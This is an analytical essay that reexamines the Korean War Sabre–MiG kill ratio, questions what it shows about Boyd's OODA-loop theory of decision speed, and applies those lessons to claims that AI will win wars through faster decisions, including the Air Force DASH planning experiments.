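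Sabre units extended their patrols by sending 16 aircraft in four groups, five minutes apart. If each group stayed for 20 minutes, the patrol lasted 35 minutes, but all 16 aircraft were in the area together for only five. MiG pilots sometimes attacked in well-spaced waves to make the Sabres use up their fuel. Taylor describes Sabre pilots gliding as far as 50 miles to Kimpo with the engine dead and one chance to land.

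The distance also made damage more dangerous for the Sabre pilots than for the MiG pilots, who might be only minutes from Antung. In October 1952 antiaircraft gunners in Manchuria hit Joe Logan's Sabre, which began to lose fuel. When the fuel ran out, Logan's leader, Robinson Risner, used his own aircraft to push Logan's from behind toward Cho-do, an island with a rescue station. Logan bailed out there but became tangled in his parachute lines and drowned.

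Radar controllers on the ground also guided MiG pilots. Paddy Harbison, a British officer who flew Sabres from Kimpo in 1952, recalled that for a long time Sabre pilots had only intelligence reports and their own eyes (in Neufeld and Watson). The Americans reduced this disadvantage by putting a radar station on Cho-do. It was not yet fully working in May 1952, but it contributed to six of the 27 MiG kills credited that month.

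All this makes the Sabres' results more impressive. If the two sides had fought over neutral ground, equally far from their bases, the Sabres' kill ratio might well have been higher.

### How many MiGs came to fight

The communist air forces had about six times as many MiGs in the theater as the Americans had Sabres, but they flew only about 25 percent more sorties. Werrell cites about 68,000 Sabre sorties to win or hold control of the air, while communist records list about 63,000 Soviet sorties and 22,000 Chinese and North Korean ones.

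The number of aircraft that fought is less certain. Werrell cites a 1970 Air Force study in which the Americans outnumbered their opponents almost two to one from July 1951 onward, apparently counting only aircraft engaged in combat. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the battles in the official history, where 28 Sabres met at least 70 MiGs on one day in September 1951 and 39 Sabres fought 73 MiGs on a day a year later. But historians tend to describe the biggest battles, and most fights were small. In June 1953 the average encounter involved between five and six MiGs.

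The table combines figures from the Air Force History and Museums Program with Taylor's count of kills for September 1952. For that month, the "engaged" column gives encounters, which the Air Force may have counted somewhat differently.

| Period | MiG sorties seen | MiGs engaged | Share engaged | MiGs credited as destroyed | Credited per 100 engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1952 | 1,857 | 706 | 38% | 64 | 9 |
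| April 1953 | 1,616 | 372 | 23% | 27 | 7 |
| May 8–31, 1953 | 1,507 | 537 | 36% | 56 | 10 |
| June 1953 | 1,268 | 501 | 40% | 77 | 15 |
| July 16–22, 1953 | 581 | 118 | 20% | 20 | 17 |

Earlier in the war, the number of MiGs in the sky was an even poorer guide to the amount of fighting. American pilots saw 3,997 MiG sorties in December 1951, the most in any month Taylor covers, and received credit for about 28 kills. In June 1952 they saw only 298 and received credit for 20. Many of the December MiGs flew high over North Korea in large training formations and went home.

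MiG pilots could avoid battle even when the stakes were high. On June 23, 1952, American aircraft bombed the Suiho hydroelectric plant on the Yalu, less than 60 miles from the main MiG bases. Just before the raid, observers had counted 250 jets on two of those airfields. About 160 took off, but none interfered with the bombing, which lasted half an hour. Taylor suggests that commanders may have moved the jets to safety in case the Americans bombed the airfields next, or that the escort of more than 100 Sabres may have deterred the pilots.

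### Attacks over the airfields

A MiG pilot could decline a fight at 45,000 feet, but he still had to land. Some Sabre pilots crossed the Yalu and waited above the airfields for MiGs to land, a practice called hawking. According to Seidov, the Soviet 97th and 190th divisions suffered almost half of their losses between January and August 1952 during takeoff or landing. Werrell cites a 1952 report to Stalin that the Soviets lost 48 aircraft in three months, 23 of them over their own airfields. The two figures may come from the same records, so they may not be independent.

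The energy equations show how helpless these pilots were. A MiG coming in to land at 500 feet and 150 miles per hour has a specific energy of about 1,250 feet. A Sabre at 20,000 feet and 545 miles per hour has about 29,900 feet. Even if the MiG pilot could gain energy at his aircraft's best rate, 164 feet per second, he would need almost three minutes to match the Sabre's energy, and the Sabre pilot could reach him much sooner.

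Captain Dolphin Overton visited an American radar station off the North Korean coast and learned where the MiGs gathered before landing. In January 1953 he used this to shoot down five MiGs in four days, becoming an ace faster than any other pilot in the war. Swiss diplomats crossing Manchuria saw one of the fights and complained. The Air Force sent Overton home and temporarily took away his medals. His success depended on good information and a willingness to break the rules, so it is hard to tell from his victories whether a Sabre could outmaneuver a MiG.

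Michael Napier likewise thinks hawking reveals little about how aircraft and pilots compared. But not every MiG that crashed near its own runway had been ambushed. Before Risner tried to save Logan that day in October, he had chased a very capable MiG pilot at treetop height, at one point flying beside him. He followed the MiG between two hangars and finally destroyed it over the airfield. A Soviet clerk could have recorded this as a loss over the airfield, though it came at the end of a long dogfight.

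The overall ratio is 5.4, based on the losses that the Soviets and Chinese admitted. As a rough estimate, if 48 percent of the 172 Soviet losses in 1952 came from hawking, excluding them lowers the ratio to 4.6. If the same share applied to all Soviet and Chinese losses in 1952 and 1953, the ratio would fall to 3.3. That is probably too low, because some of these MiGs were in real fights and because the calculation should also exclude any Sabres that MiG pilots shot down near the airfields.

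Hawking also had effects other than kills. The Soviets moved two MiG regiments to airfields farther back to protect the forward bases, so their pilots were unavailable for attacks over Korea.

### Stopping the bombers

Soviet commanders had sent the MiGs to Manchuria mainly for air defense, and their pilots could succeed without shooting down any Sabres. Their best day was October 23, 1951, when eight B-29s attacked an airfield that the communists were building at Namsi. Fifty-five F-84s stayed close to the bombers, and 34 Sabres flew higher up to block the MiGs. About 100 MiGs kept the Sabres busy while another 50 went for the B-29s. The MiGs shot down three bombers and damaged four of the other five so badly that the crews had to make emergency landings.

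The Americans in the high screen destroyed two MiGs, and the official history mentions no Sabre lost. Counting only Sabres and MiGs, the result was two to zero in the Americans' favor, although the day was a disaster for them. By the end of the week they had lost five bombers, eight others were seriously damaged, and Far East Air Forces had stopped using B-29s in daylight.

The MiG pilots partly succeeded. Thomas McKelvey Cleaver argues that they achieved their aim, since the Americans could no longer bomb North Korea at will. But the B-29 raids were meant to stop the communists from building airfields there, and by the end of 1951 the communists had given up building them. The MiG pilots were also much less effective at night. Jets helped destroy two B-29s over a railroad bridge in June 1952, but on July 30 the defenders damaged none of about 60 bombers.

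Fighter-bombers remained a target by day. Their pilots often had to drop their bombs early and flee when MiGs approached, which was a success for the MiGs even if every pilot got home. The kill ratio doesn't include this, nor does it include the Sabres' success in keeping MiGs away from UN troops.

MiGs trying to reach the fighter-bombers had to get past the Sabres and could lose heavily. On July 4, 1952, about 50 MiGs tried this near the Yalu. Sabre pilots were credited with shooting down 13 of them and lost two Sabres. That one mission produced most of the month's lopsided result. Over all of July, the Americans were credited with 16 MiGs for four Sabres lost, or 4 to 1, but on the other days combined they were credited with only three MiGs for two Sabres.

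### China's war for experience

Mao had another purpose, which was to give Chinese pilots combat experience, though he knew that some would die. His air force had been only a small body of trainees in 1949. Commanders usually withdrew a unit after five to seven engagements and sent in another. Between November 1951 and May 1952, they rotated 17 MiG-15 regiments and almost 450 pilots through the bases near the Yalu. The Chinese lost 75 MiGs in about the same period, or about one for every six of those pilots.

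Napier argues that the Chinese gave up short-term results for a long-term gain. Keeping their best units at the front would probably have improved their kill ratio but left them with fewer pilots with combat experience. Robinson goes further and says that the Chinese were winning strategically even when they lost to the Sabres.

The Chinese had a large jet air force by the end of the war, but it seems their pilots could have learned a good deal without losing so many aircraft. Taylor calls the use of Korea as a training ground unsound, both tactically and economically. Mao's decision to halt combat missions in June 1952 also suggests that losses were higher than he had expected. Still, the Chinese accepted losses to gain combat experience, which kill ratios don't measure.

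### Counting every aircraft

Napier objects to the Sabre–MiG ratio because MiGs also fought other aircraft. He lists eleven types in all, from propeller-driven Mustangs and Corsairs to B-29s, and thinks a fair account of air combat has to include all of them.

The kill ratio is much lower when it includes losses of aircraft other than Sabres. In about a month from late September 1951, Far East Air Forces recorded 40 MiGs destroyed and seven Sabres lost, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. It also lost five B-29s, two F-84s and a reconnaissance jet, and including them lowers the ratio to 2.7 to 1. That ratio counts each B-29 the same as a fighter, although a B-29 had a crew of about eleven.

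Far East Air Forces listed 139 aircraft lost in air combat during the war, including the official 78 Sabres. Counting all 139 instead of only the Sabres lowers the ratio based on admitted losses from 7.0 to 3.9. The 139 excludes American naval aircraft and the Australians' Meteors, so the true ratio would be somewhat lower.

Napier concludes that UN and Soviet fighters were almost equal and that UN pilots did better against the Chinese. The loss records only partly support the first conclusion. Even if Soviet pilots had shot down all 139 aircraft, the 319 Soviet losses would give a ratio of 2.3 to 1 against them. The lower estimate of 197 Soviet combat losses would make the ratio 1.4 to 1.

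His method is better for judging which side did well in the air war. It is less useful for Boyd's question about the two fighters, because a MiG shooting down a B-29 doesn't show whether a Sabre could change maneuvers faster. The narrower ratio is also an imperfect test of that, because it includes MiG pilots caught by Sabres while trying to reach a B-29.

### The fights that did not happen

A kill ratio covers only the fights that took place, and the pilots did not choose those fights at random. To see how much this can matter, suppose Sabres and MiGs meet 100 times. In half the meetings the Sabres are higher, and if they fight, they destroy 20 MiGs and lose two Sabres in total. In the other half the MiGs are higher, and if they fight, each side loses eight aircraft in total.

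| What the MiG pilots do | MiGs lost | Sabres lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight every time | 28 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Decline three quarters of the fights in which they are higher | 22 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Escape three quarters of the fights in which they are lower | 13 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The pilots and aircraft are the same in every row, but the ratio varies from 1.5 to 5.5. When the MiG force declines the better fights, it loses six fewer aircraft, but its ratio looks much worse.

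The MiG training formations that stayed 5,000 feet above the Sabres passed up fights in which they had the advantage, which would have raised the Sabres' kill ratio. Steven Fino, whom Robinson quotes, writes that on most days the MiG pilots chose not to fight the Sabres at all. MiG pilots also often made a single diving pass and ran for the Yalu before the Sabres could respond, which would have lowered the ratio. Nobody has sorted the war's engagements well enough to say which effect was larger overall.

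In June 1953 the Sabre pilots had a clear advantage. The Soviets had left, and bad weather may have forced the remaining MiG pilots to fly lower to find the fighter-bombers. Sabre pilots could attack from above in 70 of 92 encounters. They received credit for 15 MiGs per hundred engaged, twice the rate in April, when they were flying much the same aircraft.

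## Does the tempo theory need the 10-to-1 ratio?

Boyd's theory doesn't depend on the 10-to-1 ratio, because he worked the idea out from other aircraft and later relied mostly on land campaigns. But without the ratio, it loses its best evidence from air combat. A realistic ratio for Korea is still lopsided enough to need explaining, but the varying skill of the MiG pilots explains more of it than tempo does. Evidence from other air wars mostly supports surprise and training as explanations, and the few published tests of decision speed are only partly relevant.

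### Robinson's argument

Robinson has withdrawn the claim in *The Blind Strategist* that the loop produced the 10-to-1 ratio. He now argues that lowering the ratio resolves Boyd's anomaly better than the loop does, because if the aircraft were about equal and the result was fairly close, there is nothing unusual to explain.

Robinson then uses the lower ratio against the theory. Boyd said the Sabre's canopy and controls let its pilot complete the OODA loop faster, which should have led to a lopsided victory. If the victory was narrow, either the Sabre pilots were not much faster or being faster did not help them much. Robinson adds that Werrell, Dildy and Thompson, Cleaver and Napier all wrote detailed histories of these fights without mentioning the OODA loop. This omission is weaker evidence, since a historian can describe a dogfight well without using a theorist's terms.

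The further the ratio falls below 10 to 1, the more of the anomaly disappears. Robinson describes a war of attrition in which the Sabres did slightly better than the MiGs. That fits Cleaver's estimates, which range from 1.1 to 1.5, but not Dildy and Thompson's 5.8 or Werrell's 8.2, which Robinson also cites.

### What each ratio leaves to explain

A ratio of about 1.5 is too low for the whole war, but it is close to what the Sabres achieved against the two elite Soviet divisions. A ratio that low leaves little to explain. A small advantage in tempo could have contributed, but so could the gunsight or the g-suit. The result is awkward for Boyd's theory, because the Sabre's canopy and controls should have made those fights easier to win. If the veteran MiG pilots avoided defeat by breaking off, the theory applies mainly to opponents who stay in a losing fight.

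If the ratio was about 6 to 1, Robinson goes too far in saying that the anomaly has been resolved, because that is still a striking result between similar aircraft. But the ratio varied more than sixfold depending on the opponent, which points to pilot skill more than to anything about the Sabre.

A ratio of about 8 to 1 comes closest to the puzzle as Boyd saw it, though it relies on American kill credits. The ratio also varied widely, and Robinson notes that Werrell put it at 13 to 1 for 1953. An explanation has to include something that had changed by then, such as the departure of the better Soviet pilots. Tempo may have helped in all three cases, but it doesn't explain the result better than skill in any of them.

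Unseen attacks further limit what Boyd's theory can explain. Suppose that in Korea, as in the Air Force's Vietnam study, 80 percent of the pilots shot down were unaware of the attack. The table is based on 100 aircraft shot down in fights between Sabres and MiGs, and on the assumption most generous to Boyd, that Sabre pilots won all 20 fights in which the loser had a chance to respond.

| Overall ratio | MiGs shot down | Sabres shot down | MiGs per Sabre in the 80 unseen attacks |
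|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 86 | 14 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 89 | 11 | 6.3 |

If each side had surprised the other equally often, the Sabres' kill ratio would have been only 1.5 even if they had won every other fight. For the ratio to reach 6, Sabre pilots must also have made almost five times as many successful surprise attacks as MiG pilots did. The Sabre's canopy may have helped them see the enemy first, but radar also helped, and many of their victims were landing or too inexperienced to search the sky properly. None of these attacks involved a MiG pilot falling behind in an exchange of moves.

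### Did Boyd mean speed?

Boyd's defenders say that critics often attack a cruder theory than the one he held. In his introduction to Brown and Osinga's collection, Osinga argues that relative tempo and changes of rhythm matter more than absolute speed. A side that always moves fast gives its enemy a pattern to learn, and quick decisions are of little use to a commander who has misread the situation. Osinga reads Boyd as mainly concerned with how to keep adapting to events while preventing the enemy from doing so. Hammond also objects to treating the OODA loop as a recipe for speed.

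Boyd's own words show why so many people did. In 1976 he wrote that "we should operate at a faster tempo than our adversaries." In 1989, after taking the Marines through the four stages of the loop, he said, "We want to be able to do it quicker than an adversary." A few minutes later he reminded them, "don't think just speed." He had dropped the advice to hurry but kept the claim that the faster side has the advantage. Military planners adopted the simpler version. Osinga quotes a 1996 document from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Vision 2010*, which predicted that American forces would go through the loop "much more quickly than our opponents."

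This defense doesn't help much with Korea. Osinga accepts that in air combat a side can succeed by turning information into action faster, and he says the simple reading of the loop is valid at the tactical level. Dogfights are fought at that level, so the simple theory should work best there.

Boyd's account of where the loop came from is a stronger defense. In *Opportunity Lost*, a review of *The Blind Strategist*, Brown (2021) criticizes Robinson for repeating the story that the loop began with Korea rather than with the YF-16 and YF-17. Brown adds that Boyd did not draw the loop until 1995, after decades of work on his other ideas. According to Osinga, energy-maneuverability charts had predicted a close contest between the two prototypes, but the YF-16 did much better because it could change maneuvers faster. If so, Boyd had evidence for fast transients that did not depend on a kill ratio,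 but it was evidence about aircraft, and a theory of war needed other support.

### From the air to the ground

Boyd looked for support for the tempo theory mainly in land warfare. "Patterns of Conflict" grew to 195 slides, with examples from Sun Tzu's China to modern guerrilla campaigns. He concluded that both guerrillas and the German armored forces of 1940 avoided head-on battles and instead broke the connections that held an enemy force together. He could have made this argument without mentioning the Sabre.

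Boyd's use of land campaigns has also been criticized. Osinga, who admires Boyd, calls his use of history biased and says he used or "cherry-picked" it to support patterns he had seen in air combat. In *The Blind Strategist*, Robinson accuses Boyd of relying on self-serving memoirs by German generals and on the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, and of ignoring evidence that they were wrong. Brown replies that Boyd called Liddell Hart's book "a lot of garbage." He also points out that Robinson judged "Patterns of Conflict" by a 1978 version, although 33 sets of slides survive, several from after 1980.

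But Brown concedes that some of Robinson's criticisms raise valid questions. At conferences in 1979 and 1980, two former German generals contradicted many assumptions that Boyd and his allies had made about German methods. Brown makes a good case that Robinson has not proved dishonesty, but someone would still have to check Boyd's history campaign by campaign.

Examples are also easy to choose once the winner is known. The Forge, an Australian military website, gives the 1940 invasion of France and the 1991 American-led war against Iraq as examples of overwhelming tempo, but warns that such an advantage is easy to see in hindsight. A fair test would judge which side had the faster tempo without using the outcome as evidence, and would include campaigns that the faster side lost.

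Spiller, the Army historian who sent Boyd a critique in the early 1980s, made the more basic objection that air duels generalize poorly to land war because they involve so little friction. Friction is the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the many small difficulties, such as lost messages, muddy roads and tired troops, that make simple things hard in war. A fighter pilot moves the stick himself, but a general depends on thousands of people to carry out his decisions.

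Halving the time spent thinking could decide a dogfight but hardly affect a battle. In a hypothetical dogfight, if a pilot spends three seconds thinking and one second maneuvering, halving his thinking time shortens the cycle by 37.5 percent. If a general takes one hour to decide and his division needs eleven hours to receive the orders and move, halving his decision time shortens the cycle by only about 4 percent.

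Boyd's answer was that commanders should reduce their own side's friction and increase the enemy's. A general could give junior leaders more freedom to act, so that small units could run through short cycles of their own within the slower cycle of the whole force. This may be good advice, but it depends on trust and organization, and Spiller was right that a duel between two pilots provides almost no evidence about either.

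### Hartmann's way of avoiding dogfights

Even among fighter pilots, the most successful method did not look much like a contest of quick moves. It was the "see, decide, attack, break" method of the German ace Erich Hartmann, who had 352 credited victories. Stillion likened it to Boyd's loop, but Robinson, in *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?*, thinks the two are opposites.

Hartmann learned the basic technique as wingman to Edmund Rossmann, whose wounded arm kept him from flying hard turns. Rossmann therefore watched the enemy patiently and attacked only when he expected to surprise them. After Hartmann's first victory, in November 1942, debris from the other plane damaged his engine and he had to crash-land. He decided from then on to get very close, fire and leave at once. If the enemy spotted him first, he took what he called a "coffee break", pulling away to wait for a better chance.

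Hartmann was sure that 80 percent of his victims never knew he was there before he opened fire. The military writer Jim Storr, whom Robinson quotes, finds almost no sign in the biographies of aces that they fought through repeated moves and countermoves. He says that aces had very quick reactions but used them in a single decisive attack.

Dogfights were often short even when both pilots knew they were fighting. The American ace Robin Olds said that somebody usually went down in the first five seconds. Some fights, like Blesse's, lasted minutes, but a small advantage in tempo would have had no time to build up in the fights Olds described.

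Robinson sees a contradiction in Boyd's advice to get in, fire and get out, because a short attack leaves no time for confusion to grow. Hartmann could wait as long as he liked before attacking, so his record is better evidence for surprise and good judgment than for a faster cycle.

His method also had limits. The historian Erik Schmidt, cited by Robinson, thinks it suited the Eastern Front, where Soviet pilots were generally less capable and easier to escape. Other pilots could not always avoid a dogfight, and Boyd's teaching helped some of them. On April 4, 1965, a North Vietnamese MiG-17 was about to fire on Major Vernon Kulla's F-105. Kulla did a snap roll he had learned from Boyd, and the MiG flew past him. This was the kind of quick change Boyd had in mind, though one escape doesn't show how often such changes decided fights.

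### The supposed collapse over Vietnam

After Korea, American officers expected to win air battles by a wide margin. Angevine (2020) reports in *Adapting to Disruption* that American aircraft shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiGs between 1965 and 1968 for 55 losses, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. Between August 1967 and February 1968, they shot down only five MiG-21s, the newest MiG, and lost 18 aircraft to them. Hammond and Osinga contrast the poor results over Vietnam with the 10-to-1 ratio from Korea.

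The comparison exaggerates the decline, because the Korean figure covers only Sabres and the Vietnam figure covers American aircraft of all types. The Air Force credited all its aircraft in Korea with 900 victories for 139 losses, or 6.5 to 1. Robinson says the true ratios in the two wars were quite similar, but that requires using one of the lowest estimates for Korea. If the 118 MiGs are American credits, as seems likely, the ratio fell by about two thirds, which was a serious decline but smaller than a fall from 10 to 2.

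The Air Force responded mainly by looking for technical solutions, while the Navy had Captain Frank Ault examine everything from how manufacturers built the missiles to how pilots trained. His report led to the school known as Top Gun, which the Navy opened in late 1968. Students practiced against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. They also learned to rely on the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile because the radar-guided Sparrow often failed.

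The bombing of North Vietnam stopped in 1968 and resumed in 1972, so the two approaches could be compared. Both services used the F-4 Phantom as their main fighter.

| January 1972 to January 1973 | Navy F-4 squadrons | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| MiGs shot down | 24 | 48 |
| Aircraft lost to MiGs | 2 | 24 |
| Ratio | 12 | 2 |

The Navy's ratio is fragile, because two more losses would have cut it to 6-to-1. Still, the gap between the services is probably not luck. If they had been equally good and each result independent, the chance of the Navy suffering two or fewer of the 26 losses would have been less than 1 percent.

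Angevine considers training the key difference. Navy pilots said that fighting MiGs was like training at Top Gun, "only these guys weren't half as good." But the Navy also had a better missile, a new Sidewinder that scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the Air Force still relied heavily on the Sparrow. Information mattered too. In the summer of 1972 the Air Force opened a center called Teaball that combined radar with intercepted enemy radio messages to warn pilots where the MiGs were. The Air Force's kill ratio then improved to almost 4 to 1.

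These results make it harder to credit the aircraft for success in Korea, since two services flying the same main fighter had such different kill ratios. They fit Boyd's later view that training improves orientation. But Top Gun graduates also knew which missile to trust and what a small, agile opponent could do, and this knowledge would have helped them even if they made decisions no faster than before.

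The Air Force eventually reformed its own training, and in 1975 it began the Red Flag exercises after research showed that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions. Robinson points out that the inflated Korean ratio helped, because it convinced officers that they had lost an ability worth recovering. By about 2010, the F-15 and F-16 had together been credited with 176 victories and no losses in air combat. Their pilots had better training, radar and missiles as well as more agile aircraft, so this record can't settle the question of tempo either.

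### Tests of decision speed

A good test would change how fast one side decides while keeping its skill, information and equipment the same, which the published studies do only in part.

Robinson describes a study in which Mikel Petty and Salvador Barbosa followed one person through 2,950 simulated missions over eight years in Microsoft Combat Flight Simulator 3. The subject read about air combat, including Hartmann's method, and then tried the tactics, which were very effective when performed correctly. This mildly supports Hartmann, but the study had only one subject and did not vary decision speed.

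In another published experiment, researchers gave top strategic commanders and mid-level field commanders complete or incomplete information and limited or unlimited time. Complete information usually improved performance, but it did not help the field commanders when time was short. Time pressure usually made performance worse. This supports Boyd's belief that rushing an enemy can make him decide badly, but a commander who rushes himself may suffer the same effect. The experiment also tested a time limit, whereas Boyd's claim was about an opponent whose moves come too fast to answer.

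Most wargames are a poor test of that claim because, as The Forge notes, they treat time much as chess does. If players take turns, one who thinks faster gains no extra moves.

A simple mathematical model, which operations researchers call a stochastic duel, does allow one side to act more often. Suppose two pilots make attempts to shoot each other at random moments, at average rates r₁ and r₂, and each attempt succeeds with probability p₁ or p₂. Over many duels, the expected kill ratio is

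(r₁ ÷ r₂) × (p₁ ÷ p₂)

If the Sabre pilot acts every 3.5 seconds, the MiG pilot acts every 4 seconds, and they shoot equally well, the kill ratio is only 1.14. A ratio of 6 from speed alone would require the Sabre pilot to act six times as often as the MiG pilot.

Boyd would object that the slower pilot becomes confused, so his chance of success should also fall. If confusion halved that chance, the kill ratio would rise to 2.3. To reach 6 with the same small difference in speed, confusion would have to reduce the MiG pilot's chance of success by about 81 percent. A badly trained pilot could have started with a chance that low, without the Sabre confusing him, and the kill ratio would be the same.

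## What does Korea tell us about AI and faster decisions?

The Korean air war offers little support for the idea that AI will win wars by speeding up decisions, but it can't refute the idea either. The argument usually runs like this:

1. The side that completes its decision cycles faster wins.
2. AI makes decision cycles faster.
3. So the side that hands more of its decision cycle to AI will win.

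The Korean air war is evidence only on whether the faster side wins. Measuring how much AI speeds up decisions requires experiments with current systems. The conclusion that AI would give one side an advantage through faster decisions also needs two assumptions that its supporters often leave unstated. Decisions must stay about as good when a machine makes them, and the enemy must not gain the same speed. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, pointed out that rivals of similar strength can get similar technology. If both sides cut their cycles from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, neither gains a tempo advantage.

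### Who makes the argument

The strongest official statement is a January 9, 2026, memo from the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables." He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo does not mention Boyd, the OODA loop or Korea.

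Much of the speed Hegseth wanted was bureaucratic. He ordered officials to get new AI models to the forces within 30 days of public release. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth also said "Speed wins; speed dominates" in a speech that month, again while discussing how fast the department deploys AI. A military could install software quickly and still make slow decisions in battle.

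Other officials borrow Boyd's vocabulary. The Department of the Air Force (2026) plans to use AI to "enhance the Observe, Orient, Decide, and Act loop", and values both the quality and the speed of decisions. The Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, focuses more narrowly on speed. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, he described measuring how much the Navy had compressed the loop and asked, "can we get that down to infinitesimally small numbers?" Neither the Air Force nor Fanelli gives a historical argument for these goals.

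Researchers at the National Defense University rely more on Boyd himself. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) introduce him as a fighter pilot and extend his loop to operations that use AI. In INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, they write that Boyd "demonstrated" that orientation and tempo are central to military advantage. Boyd argued for this, but "demonstrated" is too strong, because his best evidence from air combat was a kill ratio that the enemy's records don't support.

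*The Boyd Loop Explanation of Artificial Intelligence for Policy Makers* (Yanoschik and Jones, 2024) makes the clearest link to Korea. It traces the loop to Boyd's combat experience there, then argues that AI can help a force with "Out-Boyd-Looping" its enemy, though it adds that accuracy and thoroughness matter as much as speed. It gives no kill ratio, and its history conflicts with Boyd's statement that the idea came from the YF-16 and YF-17.

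Some writers separate the loop from its history. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, uses the loop as a generic model of how staffs make decisions "rather than in its historical or Air Force-specific context." A 2025 essay from HCSS, a Dutch research institute, emphasizes that Boyd saw advantage "not in speed alone" but in disrupting how an enemy understands events.

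Most of these statements never relied on the Korean ratio, so correcting it does little to weaken them. They still need other evidence that the faster side wins, and they include very little.

### How much faster is AI?

The evidence that AI speeds up military planning is much better. In a series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force has tested AI tools against human staffs at drawing up attack plans. The table combines figures from Breaking Defense (2025), the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, and a later U.S. Air Force article on the third experiment.

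| Experiment | Human staff | AI tools | Quality of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 (reported September 2025) | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" |
| DASH-3 (reported January 2026) | Plans in about 19 minutes | Plans in under 1 minute | 48% of human plans viable; 97% for the best AI tool |

In DASH-2 the machines produced plans about 400 times as fast as people did. There is no reason to doubt that AI can do this part of a staff's work far faster than people can. Whether that speed wins battles is a separate question, and the mistakes people made about Korea suggest how to approach it.

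### Who is counting?

The 10-to-1 ratio came from American estimates of how many MiGs American pilots had destroyed. The Air Force likewise both ran the DASH experiments and judged whether the plans were viable. No enemy tried to stop the attacks, so the results can't show how many would have succeeded.

Air Force officers gave quite different accounts of DASH-2. At a conference, Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the AI's plans would work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his "measured analysis" with a press release from a few days earlier, in which a colonel said the experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical."

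Yanoschik and Jones also report success, in simulations where soldiers used an AI-enabled command system. Their source is a set of reports from the Army laboratory that ran the simulations, where Yanoschik manages a contractor's work. The results may well be right, but the laboratory was reporting on its own work, and Sabre pilots overclaimed their own victories even though they were mostly honest.

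A claim that faster decisions helped in an actual war needs evidence of results as well as speed. *90-Second War*, an article on the lessons of Venezuela and Iran from the Australian Army website The Cove, describes decision loops of under 90 seconds and calls the human in the loop "a bottleneck." Analysts "project" the 90-second figure for some instances, and it measures pace rather than results. Showing that the pace mattered would require comparing each side's losses, using the enemy's records for the enemy's losses.

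### Is it the speed or the skill?

In DASH-3 the best AI tool was faster than the human staff, and its plans were about twice as likely to be viable. If a force using that tool won a battle, nobody could tell from the victory alone whether the cause was speed or better planning. Historians have the same difficulty with the Sabre, whose pilots had quick controls but also a radar gunsight and, for much of the war, weaker opponents.

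The 97 percent may also be somewhat inflated. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it was the score of the best of several AI tools, and the best score in any group usually includes some luck. Suppose five tools are equally good, each producing a viable plan 80 percent of the time, and judges examine 30 plans from each. By chance alone, the top tool will score about 88 percent on average. Testing the winner again on new problems would remove this effect. Luck of that size wouldn't explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent.

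DASH-2 separates speed from quality better, since the machines were much faster than the people and about as accurate. An advocate of faster decisions would need to extend that comparison to the outcome of a battle between forces with equal training, weapons and information. It would also help to know whether a faster force gains as much against strong opponents as against weak ones. In Korea, the Sabre did more than six times as well against some MiG units as against others.

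### Which problems does the AI get?

MiG pilots could often choose whether to fight, which affected the kill ratio regardless of either side's ability. Military AI has a similar selection problem, because commanders and experimenters choose where to use it. In DASH-2, for example, the task was to plan strikes with a given set of aircraft and weapons on targets that had already been found. Finding the targets may be the hardest part of a real campaign.

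Suppose AI and human planners are equally good, and both succeed in 90 percent of easy strikes and 40 percent of hard ones. A cautious commander gives the AI 80 easy strikes and 20 hard ones, and gives the human planners 20 easy and 80 hard. The AI then succeeds 80 percent of the time and the human planners 50 percent. Those two figures alone would make the AI look far better.

To avoid this, commanders could assign strikes to AI or human planners at random. They should also count the missions that didn't happen because the enemy hid, jammed the sensors or moved away. Like a Sabre waiting at 20,000 feet over a MiG airfield, an AI system may be deadly in situations that a sensible opponent will try to avoid.

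### What if the picture is wrong?

James Jabara acted quickly and skillfully when he shot down the Sabre that he had mistaken for a MiG, and acting faster would only have made the mistake happen sooner.

In Boyd's terms, Jabara's orientation failed. An AI tool that turns a list of targets into a plan within seconds speeds up the decision, but the plan still depends on the list being accurate. If the targets are decoys, producing more plans for bombing them doesn't help. An advocate of such tools would have to show that the AI, or the people using it, still understand the situation correctly at the higher speed, including when an enemy is trying to fool them.

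### The advocates' best replies

One good reply is that we can't learn from Korea what a huge speed advantage would do, because the differences in speed there were tiny, like the 3.5 seconds against 4 in the invented dogfight. In DASH-2, by contrast, the AI finished its batch of plans in 1/120 of the time the staff needed.

The stochastic duel model supports the advocates' case here because it multiplies the ratio of speeds by the ratio of success rates. A side that acted 120 times as often as its opponent would win by 12 to 1 even if each of its attempts were only a tenth as likely to succeed.

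But the model includes no penalty for a failed attempt, which in war may waste a scarce missile or kill civilians. It also leaves out the time needed to carry out each decision. If aircraft need an hour to reach the target, cutting the planning from 16 minutes to 8 seconds shortens the whole operation by only about a fifth, from 76 minutes to about 60.

Checking the plans also takes time. Suppose an officer needs one minute to review each plan. Producing and reviewing the AI's 10 plans then takes about 10 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the staff's three. The advantage in plans per minute falls from 400-fold to about sixfold. That is still valuable, but getting the rest of the 400-fold gain would require skipping the officer's review.

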